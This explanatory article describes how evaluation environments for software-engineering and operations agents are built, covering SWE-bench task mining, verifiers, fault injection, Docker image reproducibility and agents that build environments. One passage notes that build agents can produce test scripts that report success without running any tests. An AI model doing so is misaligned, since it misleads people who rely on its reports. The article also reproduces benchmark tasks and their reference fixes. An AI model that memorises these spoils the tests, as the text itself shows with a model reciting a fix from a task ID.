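# Building evaluation environments for AI agents on real software engineering and operations tasks

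## What is an evaluation environment for a software agent?

An AI agent for software work is a program in which a large language model plans the work, acts on a computer, reads the result and chooses its next action. Some agents repair code. Others diagnose and repair live services, which engineers call site reliability engineering (SRE). Researchers measure how well an agent does this work by placing it in an evaluation environment, which includes everything a task gives the agent, namely the software in its starting state, the tools to inspect and change it, and the rules for how the software responds. A benchmark is a set of such tasks with one scoring method.

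AI companies act on evaluation scores. OpenAI writes in its audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. In the same audit, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used code benchmark, are broken.

### The machinery around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The *agent scaffold* is the program that connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model's chosen command to the computer, feeds the output back, and repeats this until the model stops or time runs out. Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and model together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the results. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in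 two scaffolds on *SREGym*, a benchmark of 90 failures in running systems. The model correctly diagnosed the failure in 61.5% of runs with one scaffold and 72.6% with the other.

The *evaluation harness* is a separate program that starts each environment, runs the agent in it and collects the result. It usually does this several times per task because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so "harness" alone can mean either program.

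Each attempt must start from the same state. Builders create an *image*, a frozen file system with software installed, and use it to start a *container*, an isolated running copy. A harness can start hundreds of containers from one image, and anything an agent breaks in one doesn't affect the others. One container is often enough for a code repair. An online service tends to need many because its developers have split it into microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A *cluster* is a group of machines, or one machine simulating a group, that runs these containers under a manager such as Kubernetes. Kubernetes starts the containers in units called pods, connects them and restarts the ones that crash.

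Engineers cannot tell from its source files how such a system is doing at a given moment, so they rely on its *telemetry*, the data it emits while running: metrics (numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs (lines of text that each program writes) and traces (records of a single request's path from service to service).

The last part is the *verifier*, the check that decides whether the agent succeeded. It can be a test suite, a probe of the system's state or a second language model acting as judge. The agent's own report is poor evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by announcing a reservation, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. Verifiers can also be wrong, so careful builders test them first. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) admits a task to its benchmark only if the verifier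 accepts the *reference fix*, the known correct solution, and reports failure after a *no-op run*, in which nobody repairs anything.

### The parts of a task

A complete task has five parts: a starting state, an instruction, tools, a way of responding to what the agent does, and a verifier. The instruction describes what the user wants the agent to do. The agent normally cannot see the verifier.

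Clark and colleagues formally define a problem as *P* = (*E*, *I*, *F*, *O*). *E* is the system environment, which includes the applications, their databases and the Kubernetes software that runs them. *I* is the interface, the tools through which the agent observes and changes *E*. *F* is a set of one or more faults, each aimed at a particular component. Some of them may be "noises", brief disturbances that the agent has to distinguish from the real cause. *O* is a pair of verifiers, which they call oracles. One checks the agent's written diagnosis, and the other checks the state of the system after the agent's repair. *E* and *F* together make up the starting state.

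This definition has no letter for the way the system responds, and a live system hardly needs one. If the agent restarts a service, a real service restarts. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *ITBench*, a benchmark of IT operations tasks, do write the responses down, as a loop of three functions:

- *sₜ* = *g*(*sₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*): the new state of the system follows from the previous state and the agent's previous action;
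- *oₜ* = *h*(*sₜ*): the agent observes something that depends on the state but rarely shows all of it;
- *aₜ* = *f*(*oₜ* | earlier observations and actions): the agent picks its next action from what it has seen and done so far.

The agent is *f*, and the environment's builder is responsible for *g* and *h*. The agent succeeds if the state when it stops matches the goal state. In a code repair task, *g* is simple because only the agent and the programs it starts change files. In a running service, *g* must also include user traffic, retries of failed requests, and automatic restarts, which all continue while the model works out its next command.

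*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier framework for testing agents on cloud systems, defines a problem as a task, a context and a solution. Part of the context is hidden from the agent, namely the fault and the specification for the simulated traffic. The agent can see a description of the service, documentation for the tools, and any telemetry it requests. This structure lets builders change one part of a problem and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues calculate that applying a single general fault to each of the 28 services of a social-network application in turn, and combining it with four kinds of task (detect the problem, locate it, explain it, repair it), yields 112 problems.

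### A bug in a repository and a wrong port in a shop

Developers keep a program's files in a repository, which stores each earlier version as a *commit*. Users report bugs there as *issues*. In one issue, a user of Django, a Python framework for websites, reported that its check on new usernames accepted names ending in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the issue and its reference fix, which changes two lines. The pattern for a valid name ended in a symbol that, in Python, also matches just before a final line break. The developers replaced it with one that matches only at the very end.

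To turn this into a task, a builder restores Django to the commit before the fix and gives the agent the text of the issue. The agent's change is then evaluated with two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail before the reference fix and pass after it. Here, one could run the check on a name ending in a line break and expect the name to be rejected. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the reference fix, and they catch changes that break something else. This two-line fix is small even for SWE-bench, the benchmark the task comes from. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average codebase of 438,000 lines and an average reference fix of about 33 lines.

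The operations example uses Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of 11 services, in which customers browse, fill a cart and pay. Each service listens for requests on a numbered network port. If the builder changes one setting so that the cluster forwards cart requests to a port where no program is listening, customers cannot add anything to their carts, even though the cart program is running properly and its code has no bug. The wrong setting is the *fault*, or underlying defect, and it causes the *failure*, the misbehaviour that users see. Introducing a defect on purpose is called *fault injection*.

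| Part | Django username check | Web shop with a wrong port |
|---|---|---|
| System | One repository at an old commit, in a container | 11 services in a cluster, with a program that imitates customers |
| Fault | A developer's own mistake, already in the code | A setting that the builder changes on purpose |
| Instruction | The text of the issue | An alert, such as a high error rate on one service |
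| Tools | A command line and a file editor | Queries for metrics, logs and traces; Kubernetes commands |
| Response | Files stay as the agent leaves them | Requests keep arriving, and services fail or recover as the agent works |
| Verifier | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | A comparison with the known fault, a probe of the running shop, or both |

In the Django column, the fault comes with the system because the old commit already contains the bug. The shop's builder has to create both the failure and the traffic needed to reveal it.

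A wrongly configured port is a common example in this field. Chen and colleagues' AIOpsLab and Clark and colleagues' SREGym both use it in a social-network application. In AIOpsLab, the agent has to name the faulty service, and it passes if its answer is exactly "user-service". It does not have to know that a port is involved or repair anything. In SREGym, the agent has to explain the cause in its own words and then restore the service. A judging model compares the explanation with a reference description, and a program checks the repair on the live system. An agent that scores well on the AIOpsLab version may be unable to do the SREGym one.

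### From bug collections to live clusters

The code-repair line starts with *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014), which collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, each with a test suite that exposes the bug. Until then researchers had often planted artificial bugs by hand, because real ones were hard to extract and reproduce. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) credits Defects4J with shaping the field of automated program repair, and SWE-bench with doing the same for language-model agents. Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 tasks drawn from past code changes in 12 Python repositories. The first models tested on it had no tools. A search algorithm picked out files, and the model answered with a patch, a list of lines to change. The best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task,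 and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. According to Anthropic, scores on that subset rose from 40% to above 80% within a year. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores, partly because of flawed tests and partly because of *contamination*, a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. In one of OpenAI's examples, Gemini 3 Flash could recite the fix for the Django task when given only the task's identification number.

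Early operations benchmarks were mostly collections of data. Chen and colleagues complained in 2024 that the existing ones provided only fixed tables of system measurements, or fixed questions and answers, with no system for an agent to act on. Their AIOpsLab, presented at a conference in 2025, runs real services in a cluster. So does ITBench, from the same year, where agents resolved 13.8% of the SRE scenarios. In 2026, SREGym added background noise and faults below the level of the application, such as failing disks, and Incident-Arena replaced most of the demonstration software with open-source applications that businesses deploy. Cloud-OpsBench, also from 2026, still uses recordings. It answers the agent from *snapshots*, which are a system's stored responses from the time of an incident. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent in charge of a live application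 for 90 minutes and injects about sixty faults, with around six active at a time on average, instead of the usual one fault in a clean system.

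## How is a past code change turned into a task?

Open-source projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories, already contain most of what a code-repair task needs. A developer answers an issue with a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The issue, the old code, the change and any tests that came with it become the parts of a task, as in the Django example. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by collecting these parts with scripts and discarding any case where a part was missing or didn't work.

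### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the repositories. Jimenez and colleagues took 12 widely used Python projects, including Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. Popular projects tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors.
2. Filter the pull requests. A script keeps a pull request if the maintainers merged it, if its text or commit messages link to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and if it edits a file whose path contains a word such as "test".
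3. Restore the old code. The script checks out (retrieves) the commit on which the developer based the change.
4. Assemble the instruction. It consists of the titles and descriptions of the linked issues, plus any comments that people posted before the developer's first commit. Later comments might reveal the solution.
5. Split the change. Edits to test files become the hidden tests, and everything else becomes the reference fix.
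6. Run the tests twice. With the old code installed and the new tests added, the script runs every test in the edited test files. It then applies the reference fix and runs them again.
7. Compare the two runs. The task survives only if at least one test fails in the first run and passes in the second.

When a developer adds a new function, the new tests call it by the name the developer chose. An agent that reads only the issue cannot know that name, so Jimenez and colleagues discard a task if its first test run produces the errors that Python raises for missing names.

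Getting the tests to run takes the most human work, because someone has to install each old version together with the libraries it needs. Jimenez and colleagues did this by hand for every release. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that installation is still the main bottleneck when language models do it.

| Repository | Pull requests collected | Left after the filter on issues and tests | Final tasks |
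|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| Flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All 12 | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

SWE-bench keeps only pull requests that were merged, are linked to an issue and edit a test file, which removes 88% of them. Installing the software and running the tests removes 80% of the rest. About one pull request in 40 becomes a task, but the rate is one in 20 for Django and one in 221 for Flask, a small framework for web applications. Django and SymPy together supply 54% of the tasks, so an agent's score depends heavily on how well it handles those two codebases.

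### The success rule

To score an agent, the harness restores the code from before the change, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent resolves the task if and only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the output counts as failed. A patch scores zero if the harness cannot apply it, even after automatically trying to repair its formatting. The rule ignores tests that fail both with and without the reference fix, and tests that the reference fix breaks.

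Patches receive no partial credit. In one experiment, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the reference fix edits, and 1,078 of its patches applied cleanly. Of these, 110 resolved their task. Another 26 passed all the fail-to-pass tests but broke something that had worked before, so they scored the same as the 471 patches that changed no test result.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. These tests come only from the test files that the original developer edited, so a patch can pass even if it breaks code elsewhere in the project.

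The verifier does not compare the agent's patch with the reference fix, so a different solution can pass. In one Matplotlib task, a user complained that a plotting function accepted `True` and `False` for a setting but rejected 1 and 0. The developers rewrote the check to treat any value other than text as true or false. Claude 2 added 1 and 0 as special cases, and its patch passed too.

### One task from report to verdict

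Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, can read QDP files, a text format for tables of data. A user reported that Astropy accepted commands in these files only in capitals. A file that began with `read serr 1 2` made it stop with the error "Unrecognized QDP line", although the QDP program accepts either case and people often type these files by hand. In the task, the user's report is the instruction, and Astropy at the commit before the fix is the starting state.

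Outside the tests, the developer's pull request changed two lines of one file, and these two edits are the reference fix. The first makes Astropy ignore case when identifying the type of line it is reading. The second makes it ignore case when checking for the word "NO", which marks a missing value.

Nine tests count towards the verdict. With the old code, eight pass, including `test_roundtrip[False]`, and one, `test_roundtrip[True]`, fails. Judging by their names, these two appear to be the same test, run once with ordinary commands and once with lower-case ones. After the reference fix, all nine pass, so the pull request qualifies as a task with one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests.

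Claude 2 found the right file and the right pattern, `READ [TS]ERR`, and changed it to `read [ts]err`. The new pattern matches the line in the user's example, but it no longer matches the capitals that worked before. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and broke existing tests, so the verdict was "not resolved". Claude 2 had no tools, but an agent with tools could have discovered the mistake by running the repository's existing tests.

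### Human selection: SWE-bench Verified

The automatic filters confirm that the developer's own fix passes the tests, but not that someone could write a passing fix from the issue alone. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, a user asks why a function ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a fix must give a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees.

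OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 eliminated the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for the issue text and 61.1% for the tests. With other faults included, the screening removed 68.3%. OpenAI concedes that this rule is probably overzealous, but it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

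That left roughly 540 tasks for 500 places. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take a developer more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 tasks (9%) are that long, compared with 22% of the sample. On these figures, about one in eight long tasks passed the review, compared with more than one in three short ones. With a longer change, the issue is presumably more likely to omit something, and the tests are more likely to check for something the issue doesn't state.

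The selection raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o resolved with its best scaffold from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The shift towards shorter tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed tasks that no agent could pass.

### Longer changes and private code: SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified kept SWE-bench's small repairs, and 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects larger changes. It excludes trivial edits of up to about ten lines, and its average reference fix changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. The tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, and include new features as well as repairs. No repository may supply more than 100 tasks, so a single project cannot dominate as Django does in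 SWE-bench.

The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets:

| Set | Repositories | Tasks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 open-source | 731 | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 12 open-source | 858 | Private, for later checks against the public set |
| Commercial | 18 from startups | 276 | Private code, published scores |

The startups sold access to their code. For the open-source sets, Deng and colleagues chose repositories under licences such as the GPL, which they expect to discourage AI companies from training on the code.

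Their mining procedure looks for pairs of consecutive commits in which the later one resolves a problem, even if no issue is linked. It again splits the difference between the commits into test changes and a reference fix. People then write the instruction using commit messages, pull requests and any issue that exists. Engineers build each environment by hand and run the tests several times to exclude those with unstable results. Reviewers also drop tests that are irrelevant to the instruction or too broad.

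The instruction has up to three parts. The *problem statement* reads like a GitHub issue. The *requirements* list behaviour that the tests check, and the *interface* names any new functions or classes that the tests call. One task concerns Open Library, a website meant to have a page for every published book. The problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a fallback when other sources have no data on a book. Under the requirements, a function named `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

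SWE-bench would have discarded a task whose tests call a function that does not exist yet. Deng and colleagues keep such tasks and tell the agent the function's name, which lets them include new features. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full instruction and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid but different solutions. The full instruction makes the tests fairer, but it also spares the agent much of the work of deciding what to build.

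Other builders have stayed closer to the original method. The SWE-bench website lists a Multilingual set, with 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, and a Multimodal set, with 480 tasks whose issues contain visual elements. Builders can also mine newer pull requests for tasks more recent than a model's training data.

### Breaking working code on purpose

All of these benchmarks find a change first and then try to make the old software run. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead installs the current version of a repository once, confirms that more than 80% of its tests pass, and then inserts bugs into it. If a bug makes at least one passing test fail, it becomes a task. The broken tests are the fail-to-pass tests, and removing the bug is the reference fix. A language model writes the issue text from the bug, the code of one broken test and the test output.

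Yang and colleagues create bugs in five ways:

| Method | Share of attempts that break a test | Tasks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a subtle error to a working function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| A model writes a function again without seeing the original, and sometimes gets it wrong | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| A script edits the code by rule, for instance by deleting a loop or turning a plus into a minus | 40.2% | 15,641 | none |
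| A script merges several bugs that already work | 96.9% | 10,092 | none |
| A model undoes an old pull request in the current code | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |

SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. All the tasks from one repository share an image, so the environments take up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a similar number of tasks in SWE-bench's format, with an image for each, would need 50 to 150 terabytes. They intended SWE-smith for training, where quantity matters more than in a benchmark.

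Undoing a past pull request in a newer version of the code is the method closest to mining. Reversing the old patch usually fails because the surrounding lines have since moved, so a model has to rewrite the affected files. Yang and colleagues tried this on 100 of SWE-bench's Django tasks and recreated 92, 84 of them with the same fail-to-pass tests. Because the rest of the code is newer than the bug, a line number in the original issue may point to the wrong place.

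SWE-smith's bugs are also less realistic than SWE-bench's in other ways. The median task changes only five lines. More importantly, the project's existing tests detect every inserted bug, so a developer who ran those tests would have noticed it before release. In SWE-bench, developers generally added the fail-to-pass tests along with the fix, because the existing tests had missed the bug. SWE-smith also lets the agent see and run the failing tests, whereas SWE-bench hides them.

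Training experiments offer indirect evidence on how much this matters. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on successful repairs of each kind of bug and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 9.2% of the tasks after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after edits by rule, which are too close to tell apart. It resolved only 5.7% after training on bugs that a model wrote on request. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks. Both experiments measure how useful the tasks are for training, so they are weak evidence of how well inserted bugs would rank agents in a benchmark. A test made of mined tasks may also favour a model trained on mined tasks.

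### The work that never becomes a task

SWE-bench's filters limit which engineering work it can measure. They exclude bugs that a developer notices and fixes without opening an issue, and urgent fixes submitted without a test. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't require a linked issue, and SWE-smith requires neither a linked issue nor new tests, but all three still require a test whose result changes.

Much ordinary work cannot meet the requirement that a test fail before the change and pass after it. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so a test of its behaviour passes both times. Making a program faster or easier to read usually doesn't change test results either. Documentation has no tests in the usual sense, and a pull request that only adds tests has no reference fix. New features often come with tests, but SWE-bench's check for missing names removes many of these features.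 Of the labels developers attached to SWE-bench's issues, 442 mark bugs and 167 mark features, but most mark neither.

Requiring a merged change also excludes reports that maintainers close without a fix, either because the software is working as intended or because a repair would cause more trouble than the bug. SWE-bench therefore never tests whether an agent can recognise that it should leave the code alone. The tasks also leave out conversations. Deng and colleagues note that resolving an issue often takes a long exchange between users and maintainers, sometimes with screenshots. Their own instructions answer the open questions in advance, and SWE-bench Verified excludes issues that would have raised too many questions.

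A pull request is also a small unit of work. A reviewer can take it in at once, while a migration to a new database may take dozens of pull requests over several months. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for concentrating on single pull requests and small tickets. It offers 20 longer tasks, on which agents process an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

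Mining a repository's history finds only work that changed the repository. An engineer who stops an outage by restarting a service or correcting a setting on the live system may leave no commit.

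## How is old software made to build and run again?

Checking out an old commit restores only the project's own files. To run, the program also needs an interpreter or compiler, third-party libraries, the system libraries they depend on, and sometimes a database or a network connection. A repository usually contains only a list of these things. A package manager, such as Python's pip, downloads the libraries from a public registry at build time. The registry has changed since the commit, so the same instructions can now produce different software or fail.

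### Why an old commit stops building

Many projects don't *pin* their dependencies (name one exact version of each library they use). The setup script for one Django task in SWE-bench lists `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, which allows that version or any later one. Pip normally picks the newest version that fits, so two builds a year apart can install different library versions from the same instructions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on AI models, found that SWE-bench's build instructions generally don't pin versions, even though some of the tasks date from 2015. A build can also fail if a package disappears from the registry or moves to another address. The damage so far is small, as Epoch AI built all but four of SWE-bench's 2,294 images.

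The tools change too. An engineer at Epoch AI wanted to stop pip from storing a copy of every download, and set the relevant option to 1, as current documentation advises. Some of the images then failed to build, and the engineer took a day to find the cause and the fix. The oldest tasks use Python 3.5 and pip 10, and pip versions before 19 crash when the option is set to 1. Setting it to 0 turns the storage off in those versions, and newer versions still accept 0 for compatibility.

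Software depends on the operating system's libraries as well as those of its programming language. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prebuilt library that needs a newer version of glibc, the basic C library of Linux, than the chosen system contains. Upgrading one package may fix the current error but cause a conflict elsewhere. Many requirements also stay hidden until an earlier one is met. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how installing a package can reveal a missing compiler, and installing the compiler can reveal a missing system library. Once the tests load, they may need a running service. A package's name can also differ from the name used to import it. Code that imports `docx` needs a package called `python-docx`, but one automated builder installed a different package called `docx`.

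Tests can fail even when everything installs. A test that downloads a file fails if the website goes offline or the container has no network access. A test that relies on a security certificate, or compares a fixed date with today's, can pass for years and then fail without any change to the code.

Some builds fail because the commit never worked. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failed builds of its automated system by cause. Broken source code at the commit caused between 10% and 21% of the failures, depending on the programming language, and tests that needed a key to an online service caused up to 5%. A language model did most of the sorting, so these shares are rough.

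### Pins, digests and frozen images

Once a builder has got an old commit to run, they can record the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries brought in. They also need to record the exact version of the existing image that the *Dockerfile*, the instructions for making an image with the container program Docker, starts from. People often refer to that image by a tag such as `latest`, which its publisher can move to a newer image at any time. A *digest* is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it always identifies the same files. One of the SWE-bench Dockerfiles that Epoch AI reproduces, however, starts from an image tagged `latest`, and SWE-bench's setup for some Matplotlib tasks upgrades every system package to its current version.

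If a package has vanished, pinning its version doesn't help, but a prebuilt image does. The builder follows the instructions once and publishes the resulting file system, so anyone who downloads it gets the same files and skips the build. But a frozen image is hard to adapt. Epoch AI offers 2,290 images for the most common type of processor but only 1,819 for arm64, the type in recent Apple computers, and it has not tested the arm64 images.

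Identical files can still behave differently on another machine. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of about 21,300 environments, on their own computers. They discarded about 2,500 (12%) because the reference fix did not run successfully there. They don't give the causes, but a container image doesn't fix the date, the network, or the available memory and processors. For their own collection, they gave each container four processor cores and 24 GB of memory so that tests running at the same time would not compete for resources.

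Other tests, which programmers call flaky, give varying results on the same machine, for instance because they depend on timing. SWE-bench requires every listed test to pass, so a single test that fails at random in 5% of runs will reject 5% of correct patches. The usual remedy is to run the tests several times with the reference fix and remove any whose result changes, as Deng and colleagues did in SWE-Bench Pro. A few repetitions catch only the worst cases, because a test that fails at random with probability *p* passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test with a 5% failure rate has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

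### Storing thousands of images

SWE-bench builds its images in three stages:

- The *base image* contains Ubuntu Linux and conda, a program that can install many different versions of Python.
- The *environment images*, about 60 in all, each add one Python version and a set of libraries. The 850 Django tasks share 12 of them.
- The *instance images*, one per task, add the repository at the right commit and anything else that this task needs.

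According to SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide*, storing every image takes about 2,000 GB. By default, the harness therefore keeps only the images from the first two stages, which take about 100 GB, and rebuilds the instance images for each evaluation. Rebuilding takes time and repeats the downloads that can go wrong.

Epoch AI found that the full set of SWE-bench images takes up much less space than the sum of the images' sizes. Each main instruction in a Dockerfile creates a *layer*, which records the files that the instruction added or changed. An image is a stack of layers, and Docker stores each layer only once, however many images contain it. The sizes of SWE-bench's images add up to 3,129 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), but their distinct layers occupy only 684 GiB.

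Epoch AI then reduced this further by moving files into layers that more images share. In the Django task above, the instance stage downloaded the whole repository, creating a 330 MB layer. The project's history, which is largely the same for every Django task, made up 291 MB of that. Epoch AI moved the download to the environment stage, where 12 images contain it instead of 850. The instance stage now only switches the files to the right commit, and its layer is 40 MB. If all Django tasks were like this one, their top layers would shrink from about 280 GB to 34 GB. Many Matplotlib images were even larger because each installed its own copy of typesetting and video software. In one, moving that software down a stage cut the top layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

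After these changes and a few smaller ones, all 2,290 images fit into 67 GiB, and the 500 for SWE-bench Verified take up 30 GiB instead of 189. Instruction order also affects build speed. When a builder changes one instruction, Docker has to rebuild its layer and every layer after it, so the instructions that change most often should come last.

With the images ready to download, Epoch AI ran the 500 Verified tasks in 62 minutes, or under eight seconds per task, on a single machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The developers of OpenHands, an agent scaffold, had reported more than ten minutes per task on one machine, though probably a weaker one. Epoch AI's run was also fast because it limited each attempt to 300,000 tokens and its model providers let it use about two million tokens a minute. Agents on today's longer tasks can use many times 300,000 tokens, and smaller images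 don't reduce the time that takes.

### Agents that build environments

Jimenez and colleagues installed each release of SWE-bench's 12 projects by hand. For thousands of repositories, builders now leave this to agents, most of which follow a similar procedure:

1. Read the repository's documentation, its lists of dependencies and the configuration of its automated tests.
2. Write a Dockerfile, and a script that runs the relevant tests.
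3. Build the image, apply the reference fix and run the script.
4. If something fails, read the error, work out whether the Dockerfile or the script is to blame, revise it and try again.
5. Run the script without the reference fix and confirm that it now reports failure.

*SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among four agents. One explores the repository, one writes the Dockerfile, one writes the test script, and the fourth analyses the results and sends corrections to whichever agent made the mistake. The agents stop after five rounds. The system also keeps every finished environment and gives the agents the one from the nearest version of the same project as an example.

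Test programs print their results in many formats, and builders used to write a separate program to read each one. SWE-Factory also avoids this work by having the script print the test command's *exit code*, a number that every program returns when it ends, with zero meaning success. Guo, Wang and colleagues checked 2,085 test logs by hand, and the exit code correctly showed whether the tests had passed in all of them.

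RepoLaunch's agent works inside a running container, where it tries commands, searches the web for help with errors, and saves the container as an image once most tests pass. Another agent then picks out the few commands needed to rebuild the project after a code change. Compiled languages such as C++ and Rust need this step because an edit has no effect until the program is recompiled. The agent also writes a program that turns the test output into a result for each test. Li and colleagues left out the file-editing tool when they built code-repair tasks, in case the agent fixed the bug the task was about. RepoLaunch handles nine languages and works on both Linux and Windows.

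*MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saves time by adapting an existing environment instead of building a new one. The system first looks for an environment built for the same version of the project. If there is none, it takes the closest newer one, since newer environments usually still support older code. An agent then adds only the missing commands. In a test on Python repositories with ten tasks each, 39% of the tasks could reuse an environment. The share of tasks whose tests passed under the reference fix rose from 40.5% to 59.0%, and the average time fell from 71 minutes to 39. With only one task per repository, there was almost nothing to reuse and the benefit disappeared.

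*DockSmith* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) improves the model by training it on successful runs of SWE-Factory's method. The researchers recorded the method on many repositories, using a controller that stepped in whenever SWE-Factory's agents kept repeating themselves without progress. Training a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, on the successful attempts raised its success rate on Multi-Docker-Eval, Fu and colleagues' benchmark for this kind of work, from 19.5% to 39.7%.

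OpenSWE, a collection described by Fu, Wu and colleagues, is notable mainly for its scale. In about two weeks, 64 machines produced 45,320 environments from 12,800 Python repositories. Network failures had often interrupted downloads in a pilot study, so the team prepared base images for Python 2.7 and for 3.5 to 3.14, and copied the repositories from a local store. It told the agents to put stable instructions early in the Dockerfile, for the same reason that Epoch AI rearranged SWE-bench's. A final agent reads the logs of successful builds to catch scripts that report success without running any tests.

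| System | Tested on | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Factory | 671 issues from 12 repositories in 4 languages | 40.1% became valid tasks | 4.5¢ per issue |
| RepoLaunch | 152 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro | 78.9% built; 64.5% also yielded the known fail-to-pass tests | About $1.70 per task, in a separate run on new GitHub issues |
| MEnvAgent | 1,000 tasks from 200 repositories in 10 languages | 38.4% valid | 60 minutes per task |
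| DockSmith | 334 issues from 40 repositories in 9 languages | 39.7% valid | 234,000 tokens per issue |
| OpenSWE | About 572,000 Python pull requests | 45,320 environments | About $20 per environment |

The success rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. SWE-Factory reached 40.1% on tasks its developers selected but 29.8% on MEnvAgent's 1,000 tasks, where it also took 75% longer than MEnvAgent. RepoLaunch's 152 tasks come from benchmarks whose creators had already got all of them to run.

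The costs are no easier to compare. SWE-Factory's 4.5 cents is the cost of one attempt, and a valid task costs about 11 cents when failed attempts are included. OpenSWE kept about one environment for every 13 pull requests in its pool, so its $20 presumably covers many failed attempts. Fu, Wu and colleagues spent $891,000 on construction and another $576,000 on having a model attempt the tasks, so that they could select those of a useful difficulty for training. About 9,000 environments remained after this selection.

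### When is a built environment correct?

A builder needs a rule for deciding that an environment is finished. The rules in use differ greatly in strictness:

| Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The install or build command ends with exit code zero | The program may not start, and its tests may not load |
| The container launches | Tools may be missing, or libraries may have the wrong version |
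| The test suite runs to the end | Tests may have been skipped or never found |
| The number of tests found matches a certified count | The tests may load and then fail |
| The tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it | Parts of the project that these tests don't use may be broken |

*RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these standards under one name. For Python, its "setup success rate" is the share of verified tests that pass, and its system reaches 63.2%. For Java, Rust and JavaScript, a repository counts as a success if a command such as `npm install` ends without an error, which is much easier to achieve. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the logs and judge whether the test run was complete, instead of relying on exit codes. By that standard, its system succeeded on 75% of 112 projects in nine languages.

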